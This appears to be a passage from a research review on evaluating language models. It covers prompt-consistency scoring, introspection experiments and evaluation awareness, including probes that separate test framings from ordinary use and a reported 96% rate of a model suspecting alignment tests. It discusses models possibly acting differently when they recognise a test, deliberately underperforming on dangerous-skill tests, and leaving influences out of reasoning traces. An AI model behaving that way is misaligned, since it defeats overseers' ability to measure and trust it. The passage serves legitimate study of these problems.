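There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs from six. With five right answers, every choice includes at least one of them, so the first score is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices exclude the wrong answer, so the second score is 5/15, or 33%.

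| Right answers in six runs | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The strict score for a family multiplies the last column across its four prompts to estimate the chance that all 16 attempts are right. If the model got each prompt right five times out of six, the strict score would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%, while the lenient score, for at least one right answer in 16, would be 100%. So the same model could look almost useless or perfect, depending on which score the researcher reported.

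The 1% is an estimate from only six runs of each prompt. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5/6 on every prompt would get all 16 right about 5% of the time, and in six runs it would sometimes get a prompt right six times and sometimes four.

### Are the failures random?

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict family score, they averaged 85.8%.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
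|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The best models' low strict scores seem to come mostly from prompts they consistently fail rather than from random behaviour. The top five averaged 96.9% on one try. If every attempt had that chance independently, they would get all 16 right only 60% of the time. If instead about 3% of prompts always failed and the rest always succeeded, with the bad prompts scattered at random among the families, they would get all 16 right about 88% of the time. The actual figure was 85.8%, much closer to the second case.

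GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of a model failing the same prompts repeatedly. Four tries at a prompt instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it nearly always failed a prompt it had failed once. For GPT-6 Luna, four tries raised the score from 74.8% to 85.4%, so many of its failures were random. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the strict score, averaged over all 18 models, to prompts that a model never got right, and about half to variation between runs.

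If a model always fails one prompt in a family of four reworded prompts but solves the other three, it might depend on the wording, or that prompt might be harder. Models often failed the same prompt in a family, which suggests that difficulty was involved. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. If each model were sensitive to wording in its own way, the failures should have been more spread out. The models may also share a weakness to certain wording, because developers train them on similar text.

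It isn't obvious whether a variant's difficulty should be judged by how hard it is for people or for models. People did worst on the mathematical and verbal tasks and best on the visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Adding one more overlapping object might make no difference to a person but a large difference to a model.

### What the selection does to the scores

Every prompt in the exam had made at least one model fail, so, as Kelly and colleagues point out, the scores do not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The failures came mostly from older models, and 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. This prevents the worst kind of selection, in which a model looks bad because the researchers picked prompts from its own unlucky runs. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones, so the prompts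 are probably still harder for them than a random sample of easy questions.

The selection had the opposite effect on people's scores, raising them from 80.3% on the 315 seeds to 90.8% on the 136 seeds in the final exam. The researchers had kept only seeds that at least three of four people solved, so the final score could not have been below 75%.

People also answered only the seeds, and each person answered a seed only once. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on every attempt would get all four prompts right 68% of the time and all 16 attempts right 21% of the time. Real people might do much better, because someone who has understood a question usually understands it the next time too. The best models were more accurate than people on a single try, but the exam can't show that they are less consistent, because nobody measured people's consistency.

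### A missing capacity or an unreliable one

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of capability, since the models solved nearly every family at least once. But one success in 16 attempts is weak evidence. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question would almost always succeed at least once. The better evidence is that, in nearly every family, the models got at least one prompt right in three or more of six runs. But if that was the easiest prompt in the family, they may still lack the capability that the hardest one requires.

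The strict score, by contrast, is too harsh a test of whether a capacity exists. Few people would say that an accountant can't add because she gets one sum in 16 wrong. The strict score also counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and counting refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The strict score does make sense for deciding whether to leave a model working unattended, where one mistake could do serious harm.

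We learn more from what makes the failures go away than from either score. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. It could evidently do these tasks, but not reliably when it reasoned less. On visual tasks, the same change raised the score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If a model still miscounts the keys on a ring after thousands of tokens of reasoning, it may not have taken in enough detail from the picture to count them. That looks more like a missing capacity, at least for pictures of that kind.

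Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual errors. Simple text procedures produced 132 failures, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer, so it could do the task but failed to report the result. In 8% of all wrong runs, the model missed the changed detail in a question and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is the dependence on familiar wording that Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected. A model that makes this mistake every time can't reliably solve such puzzles as written, even if it always solves the original.

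## Can prompts test whether a model knows its own states?

A model that sometimes fails is much easier to use if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The simplest way to test this is to ask the model, but its statements about itself are weak evidence. Its training text includes many people's descriptions of their doubts, feelings and reasoning, so it can convincingly describe an inner state it doesn't have.

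In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer questions itself or hand them to a teammate. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 included the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions but not the model's own. In explanations it volunteered, the model gave its own score as 11 out of 50 in one case and 32 out of 50 in another. In a third, it correctly noted that it had no score of its own to compare.

Reasoning traces can also omit what influenced a model's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour.

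### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set out two conditions a test must meet before success on it counts as introspection.

The first is privileged access, which means the report depends on information about the model's internal state that nobody could recover from the input alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. A model that reports low confidence on an obviously hard question may not have privileged access.

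The second condition is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from the model's representation of one of its own representations. Introspection in this sense needs a representation such as "I produced that answer by guessing". Classifying a film review as positive is not introspection, because the model is representing the review's tone, not one of its own representations.

No accuracy score can establish the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be right nearly every time without representing the activations as anything. To distinguish this rule from a real monitor, researchers need cases where the two would give different answers, and eventually evidence from inside the model.

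### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's Delegate Game looks for privileged access without asking the model to describe itself. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of hard questions in an ordinary test, and the researcher records which answers are right.
2. A new prompt shows the model 50 of the questions, with its own answers and whether a teammate got each one right.
3. The model gets further questions from the set. It can answer each one or hand it to the teammate, and it should try to get as many right as possible for the team.

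The questions covered advanced science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model could keep the questions it got right earlier just by handing over those that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's length, subject and share of non-letter characters. He also controlled for people's difficulty ratings on the science questions and for the type of answer on the factual ones. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he added its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

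After these controls, the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and the four sets of questions. Earlier correctness therefore explained at most 9% of the remaining variance in that decision, and few models showed a significant correlation on all four sets.

Earlier correctness is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Entropy is more sensitive. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the answer options:

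H = −Σ p · log₂ p

With four options, the entropy H is 2 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between entropy in the first test and the decision in the game reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means entropy accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variance in its decisions.

The models did not use this information well. Surface cues often predicted their decisions as well as correctness or entropy did, and nearly 30% of the cues associated with handing over a question were also associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models tended to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the sets.

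The game still measured confidence better than direct questions did. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings followed the surface cues more closely than their decisions in the game had. In most cases, the ratings also followed entropy less closely than the decisions had.

### What the controls could miss

The remaining correlations show that the models' decisions depend on something related to their own uncertainty that the listed cues don't capture. This counts as privileged access only if an outsider couldn't get it from the question.

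Two questions about when a person was born can match in subject, answer type and length, even if one is about a president and the other about a minor botanist. A model could hand over the question about the botanist because rare names usually make questions hard, a rule that an outsider could also follow. Controlling for the estimate of how many educated people would know the answer should remove some of this confound, but probably too little, because the estimate is a single noisy number. If the model guesses that few people know an answer because it is unsure itself, the control also removes some of the self-knowledge that the game is meant to measure.

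A better control would be a second model of similar ability that reads the same questions and predicts which ones the first will get right. If its predictions explained the first model's decisions just as well, there would be no reason to credit the first model with privileged access. Ackerman's list doesn't include this control, though he does raise the possibility that developers have trained some models to know which types of question they are bad at.

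The answer format is another confound. When the model can reply with either an answer or a letter that hands the question over, the two replies compete for probability. If nearly all the probability is on "B", little is left for handing over, so the model will keep questions it is confident about even without assessing its own confidence. Ackerman tested several models on a version in which they first gave only their decision to answer or hand over. The correlations with entropy shrank but mostly remained, so this competition may explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

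### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, described earlier, Ackerman told models that their previous answer was wrong and compared the results with those after a neutral message. The prompt omits the previous answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

A model that already changes 60% of its answers after the neutral message can rise by at most 40 points, so he divided each rise by the largest possible one:

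normalised change rate = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c is the share of answers that change after the model is told it was wrong, and c₀ is the share that change after the neutral message. In the earlier example, c is 45% and c₀ is 30%, so the score is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

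A model could also raise its change rate without predicting its own answer. Ackerman tested three such strategies on the 12 models for which he had probabilities:

| Strategy | What it would produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Chance accuracy on questions the model first got wrong | Ruled out for every model whose change rate rose |
| Choose an unlikely option | Few switches to the model's original second choice | Ruled out for most models |
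| Make a noisier choice | Higher entropy than in the first test | Still possible for several, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3 |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had raised change rates that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

A fourth strategy could produce the same results. Being told that an answer was wrong suggests that the obvious answer is a trap, so a sensible solver would move to the next most plausible option, whoever had given the first answer. This would produce switches to the second choice and better than chance accuracy without extra noise. It would also explain why all the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first. To test it, a researcher could tell the model that somebody else had answered the question wrongly. If the model avoided the same option just as often, its success in the original game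 would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their output would be if they received a certain prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. Training also raised GPT-4o's accuracy about itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the method failed on more complex tasks.

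Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict the second character of its answer by simulating itself, working out the answer internally and then reading off the character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but say it would not be second-order computation, since the model only has to produce the answer and inspect it. The outside model may also have been at a disadvantage, because its questions also used "you" even though they were about another model.

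Song and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training and design, so Llama's guesses may fit Llama better simply because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. They tested this with the grammar questions described earlier, on 294 pairs of sentences. For every two models A and B, including A with itself, they measured how well A's answers to questions about grammar correlated with B's sentence probabilities. A regression then separated similarity from being the same model:

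r(answers of A, probabilities of B) = b₀ + b₁·Similarity + b₂·Same + error

"Same" is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access, b₂ should be positive. The correlation rose with similarity, but there was no evidence of an extra advantage when A and B were the same model.

This regression would miss perfect introspection. If A's answers matched its own probabilities exactly, they would correlate with B's probabilities as strongly as A's probabilities do. That correlation is one of Song and colleagues' two similarity measures, so similarity would fully explain the answers' correlation with B's probabilities, and b₂ would be zero. Perfect introspection isn't realistic here, because the models' answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, but the regression could partly hide a weaker form in the same way.

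The other measure avoids this flaw. It sorts pairs by how the models are related. The closest pairs are copies of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Models did not predict themselves significantly better than they predicted these copies, but agreement was so weak overall that a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

Later comparisons also provide evidence against privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The other model predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. Song, Harvey Lederman and others also examined a claim that models can report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model can infer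 the temperature just as well from the same text, where erratic writing is visible to any reader.

Singh and colleagues consider a study by Dillon Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about five features of something such as a condo or a refrigerator. The strengths of these preferences never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the models reported how much weight they gave each feature. The correlations between their reports and the weights behind their choices were 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the versions without this training.

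An outsider who saw only the question could not have known these weights, but an outsider who had watched the models make many choices could have estimated them. Whether this counts as privileged access therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. The result also does not show whether the models observed their own decisions or had stored a fact about their preferences during training.

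### Labels made from a model's own activations

Another type of test derives the correct answers from the model's own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". They measured the model's activations along one direction and used the results to divide the descriptions into two groups. The model then saw labelled examples and had to predict the group for new descriptions. Because the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to require access to those activations.

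Singh and colleagues showed that a model could succeed at predicting labels derived from its own activations without knowing its own states. One set of labels came from a direction that separated acceptable actions from wrong ones, so the model could succeed by judging the actions. When they shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common answer. For labels based on the direction in which activations varied most, they trained a classifier on the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. This classifier matched or beat the model using only information from the input.

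Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test of whether models can tell which of two conflicting facts dominates their processing, the one they learned in training or a false one in the prompt. With three possible answers for each, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the learned fact and 42% about the false one. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are. The Delegate Game's controls could miss this sort of cue.

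These results show that success on the tests does not require privileged access, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack it. After the labels were shuffled, the model had to find an arbitrary direction among thousands from a few hundred examples. A person with excellent introspection might also fail to guess which combination of inner signals an experimenter had chosen.

### Injecting a thought

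A researcher can rule out clues in the input by changing a model's activations while leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models at Anthropic. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents the concept.
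2. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations while the model processes the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The order in the last step matters because a model could otherwise notice that it was writing about dust for no reason and infer that somebody had interfered. With the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

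Lindsey tested whether the injection simply made the model more likely to answer "yes" by asking unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The injection did not make "yes" more common. The model also did not seem to be reporting an injection just as a way to mention the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Random vectors had to be larger before the model detected them at all, and even then it did so in only 9% of 100 trials.

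In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often claimed the word was intentional if he had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting the concept of bread after the reply did not increase such claims.

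This result is harder to explain as a general sense that something is wrong, because an injection should then have made the model more likely to reject the word. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations. This could be a fairly simple check of whether those activations made "bread" likely, and writing about bread in the sentence might have had the same effect as injecting it.

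Lindsey called the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He also proposed that the model might have a mechanism that detects when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. His critics later tested a similar explanation.

### Altered activations or an altered prompt?

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is happening" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which only the prompt was unusual. In these prompts, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response. They used open-weight models because outside researchers can't change Claude's activations.

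Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought when nothing had happened. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt. But it had to choose between an injected thought and no thought, and "injected" was arguably the closest answer available.

The fairer version also let the model answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

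| What the researchers changed | "Nothing" | "Activations" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| The activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| The prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers had changed the model's activations, it identified the activations and the prompt as the cause about equally often. None of the models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern reliably distinguished changes to their activations from changes to the prompt.

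The bottom row suggests that the test contains a task demand. The model had just read that it was obsessed with, say, olives, yet it answered "nothing" 55% of the time. A model that understood the question could have answered correctly by reading the prompt, without introspection. The tested model's failure is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect changes to its activations. Singh and colleagues conclude more narrowly that success in the original two-way test isn't enough to show introspection, and their results support that.

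### Information the model has but doesn't report

Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) also repeated the injection experiment with open models. The models could often detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common concepts. Naming the right concept may not add much evidence of introspection. Lindsey points out that a model that has noticed an injection will tend to name the injected concept because the injection also makes the model more likely to mention it.

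Other models have failed even to detect a change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that their reports were no better than chance. But a linear probe trained on the activations told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained information that the models left out of their answers. A model trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right.

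The yes-or-no format may have hidden some of the model's ability to detect changes to its own activations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it tended to be less confident in that answer when its activations had been altered. Given a random pair of trials, one altered and one unaltered, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the altered trial 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

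Success can also be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it to name the altered sentence. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It couldn't have done this through a bias towards "yes" or by detecting only that something was odd. But a linear probe could already find the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy early in training, when the model was still guessing. Even in networks with random weights, the alteration left a trace that a probe could detect at later tokens.

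So the model may only need to detect a strong, simple signal left by the alteration, and that ability wouldn't help it explain its reasoning or judge its own answers. The score also depended heavily on where Rubin and colleagues made the alteration. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they made it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so testing only layer 6 would have made the same model's ability look much weaker.

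### How much should introspection require?

Researchers don't agree on what self-knowledge in a language model would be. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) contains a wide variety of definitions from the field. One reply to Singh and colleagues is that their second condition asks for more than the positive studies claimed. Singh and colleagues concede that the studies they criticise define introspection functionally, by what a model can do.

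Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed one such definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. A successful injection trial meets this definition even if the model only detected an anomaly. The rule that prints a message whenever activations are large would also meet it. Song and others find the definition too weak, because it also covers a model that infers its sampling temperature by reading its own text. They would require the model to use a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

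Lindsey's definition is closer to the second condition than this reply suggests. It requires the model to represent something about its own state before reporting that state, and he acknowledges that his experiments are only indirect evidence of this. But he allows the representation to be minimal, such as one that registers that a thought was unusual in its context. On that view, detecting an anomaly in one's own processing could be a basic form of introspection. For Singh and colleagues, an anomaly signal wouldn't be enough unless the model represented it as being about its own processing. The dispute is therefore partly about what should count as introspection.

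A functional definition still requires the report to be accurate, so some objections remain. "Something unusual is happening" is true whether a researcher has changed the activations or the prompt, but "someone injected a thought" is true in only one of those cases. If a model can't tell the two cases apart, only the vaguer report is justified under either definition.

For many practical purposes, a model doesn't need privileged access to its own states. A clinic that wants a model to pass difficult cases to a doctor could rely on surface cues if they identified those cases reliably. Privileged access becomes useful when the cues are misleading, as when a question looks easy but the model can't answer it correctly.

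Showing more than this requires evidence from inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 follow-up to the injection experiments, provides some initial evidence by tracing detection to computations spread across many directions in the activations. This rules out a mechanism as simple as checking the activations' size. But the mechanism it found is still a form of anomaly detection, so the result doesn't settle whether the model represents the anomaly as its own.

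The Delegate Game could support a more direct test. Researchers could look for an internal signal that predicts when a model keeps a question instead of delegating it, then strengthen that signal without changing the question. If the model kept more questions but gave the same answers to them, the signal would be separate from the process that produces the answers. Researchers would still need to check that the signal tracked the model's own chance of being right rather than just how familiar the names in the question were.

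## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her ball is easy to recognise as a test, since hardly anyone needs to know the answer. Researchers try to measure this ability like any other, but it can also confound every other probe. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

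Recognising a test matters more for claims about what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats when nobody seems to be checking, than for claims about what it can do. If a model tries harder because it recognises a test, the result still gives a good indication of whether it can work out where Sally will look. But a model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, and then even a claim about what it can do would be wrong. Comparing two conditions gives some protection, because the effect of recognising a test should roughly cancel if both conditions look equally like one.

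### Asking, reading and decoding

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds a closed question to the end of a transcript and has a model decide whether the conversation came from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Of its 20 questions, 17 are direct and three rely on indirect cues, because the word "evaluation" might influence the answer. A transcript's score is the share of questions the model answers with "evaluation".

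The main measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.83 for leading models and about 0.92 for people.

These results depend on how realistic the tests are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI lab, and models asked to tell the simulated transcripts from real ones performed close to chance. Asking also introduces the possibility of a test into the prompt, so a model that answers correctly may never have considered that possibility while doing the task.

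Reading the reasoning trace avoids that problem, but a trace can leave out things that influenced the answer. A linear probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. In one common version, researchers run the model on prompts framed as tests and on prompts framed as ordinary use, then subtract the average activations:

v = mean activations (test framing) − mean activations (ordinary framing)

They score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along the direction v. Because v comes from a subtraction, it also reflects other differences between the two sets, for example if the test prompts are more formal or more often multiple choice.

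### A test or the layout of a test?

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a prompt from its layout by combining each purpose with each layout. The prompts came from four sources: questions from standard benchmarks, opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues, prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and similar user prompts that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

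The usual training uses only benchmark questions and user prompts. Paired training uses all four kinds of prompt, so the probe can no longer infer a prompt's purpose from its layout. The percentages are the share of prompts that each linear probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Intended answer | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
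| User prompts | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the linear probe sorted prompts almost perfectly by layout, regardless of their purpose. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user prompts used in training. Formal language can't explain it either, because the linear probe classified almost none of the user prompts as tests after a model had rewritten them in an academic tone but left them free-form.

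Devbunova concludes that paired training let the linear probe learn the real distinction. That seems too generous, because the prompts used to check it came from the same four datasets as the training prompts. Both kinds of "ordinary" prompt came from one collection of user conversations, so the linear probe could identify them by the topics people typically raise there. The first line of a dialogue rarely shows that it comes from a benchmark, yet the linear probe classified 100% of such lines as tests, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the dataset.

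Devbunova also tried both linear probes on 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests, and neither classified any of them as a test. We would expect this if paired training fits linear probes to particular datasets. But Llama may not have represented those prompts as tests, in which case the probes were right about the model.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

With the layout fixed, a researcher still has to choose the words that announce a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six test framings and six ordinary framings, put identical task text inside each, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair gave one direction v per model. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts by taking its AUROC at each layer and recording the largest distance from 0.5.

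Other researchers had used scores like this to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël calculated the correlation between score and model size for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on which test framing was paired with which ordinary framing. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. For one test framing, changing only the ordinary framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of the trend, and Noël's range includes both results.

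Correlations across four models are unstable, so a mix of positive and negative signs is not surprising alone. Noël calculates that a mix this thorough would occur 83% of the time even if there were no overall trend. Better evidence comes from splitting the 400 prompts in half and measuring each pair's trend twice. The two sets of trends agreed closely, with a corrected reliability of 0.87. So each pair has its own consistent trend across these four models, although that trend might not hold for other models. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families, one of them with six sizes.

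Noël then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8%. The reliability of a comparison between models, which would be 1 if the scores reflected only lasting differences between them, is

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

Here M is the variance between models, F and I are the variance from models responding differently to different framings and to different test items, respectively, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher uses *k* pairs of framings and *n* blocks of items. With one pair and one block, the reliability is 0.018. Adding items without limit raises it only to 0.021, because F/k doesn't shrink. That limit implies that F is about 47 times M. Adding framings without limit would raise the reliability to 0.541. A study with one framing and thousands of items therefore has the same weakness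 as a false-belief study with one scenario in thousands of versions.

Noël recommends at least nine framings to reach the conventional reliability of 0.80. This assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough.

The 400 scoring prompts were also flawed, because a classifier that only counted words separated the tests from the ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" indicated ordinary use. A linear probe could therefore score well by detecting multiple-choice questions. As a check, Noël randomly swapped which prompt counted as the test in each pair from one of the published studies, so that the resulting directions carried no information about evaluation. Their scores were still 70% to 116% of the published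 ones.

The other study's trend held up better. Across 15 models, its correlation between model size and score fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël lacked the materials to run the stronger check with swapped labels on that study.

### How far does matching the pairs help?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their directions from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. The prompts in one pair differed only in that one said "You are talking to a real user:" and the other said "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The matching serves the same purpose as the matched rewrites used to study gender effects. In all six open-weight models they tested (7 to 49 billion parameters), the direction from the best layer separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real user conversations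 with an AUROC above 0.7.

This answers part of Devbunova's objection. The two halves of each pair had the same layout, so the direction can't have come from a difference in layout. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts they scored, unlike the pairs, differ in topic, style and length. A direction built from matched pairs could still overlap with one of those differences and separate the prompts for that reason. Random directions did worse, so the result doesn't hold for just any direction. A harder control would use a direction built from matched pairs that differ in something unrelated to testing, such as whether the user is a teacher or a nurse.

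Matching doesn't answer Noël's objection, because Noël's pairs were also matched, with identical task text, and still gave quite different directions. Directions from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, while directions from different framings were on average about 68 degrees apart (90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common). Heidari and colleagues used a single set of pairs, so their study can't show how much the results depend on the wording of the pairs. A convincing study would need several sets of matched pairs, scored on prompts that vary purpose and layout independently, as Devbunova's do.

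Their best evidence that the direction is related to evaluation comes from changing the models' activations. Pushing the activations towards the test side made three of the four models tried talk more about being evaluated, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A difference in layout would not obviously do that. But the pairs mention an evaluator, so the push may only have made the models more likely to mention evaluators, as can happen with any injected concept.

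On their own, the models rarely mentioned being tested. A second model scored their answers to 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark and gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a zero. The linear-probe scores hardly predicted which answers would score above zero, with correlations below 0.19. Heidari and colleagues take this as a sign that what a model represents can differ from what it says. That may be true, but all 1,000 prompts were tests and nearly all the scores were zero, so there was very little variation to predict.

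### Mythos 5.2 and the 96% figure

Leading models bring up the possibility of a test much more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

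Given this rate, researchers can't assume that a leading model believes a test scenario is real. But the figure alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from ordinary use, because all the cases were tests. If it also considered the possibility of a test in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would carry almost no information, whereas a rate of 5% would mean it was very good at spotting tests. LLaMA2's high score on the original faux pas test was hard to interpret for the same reason.

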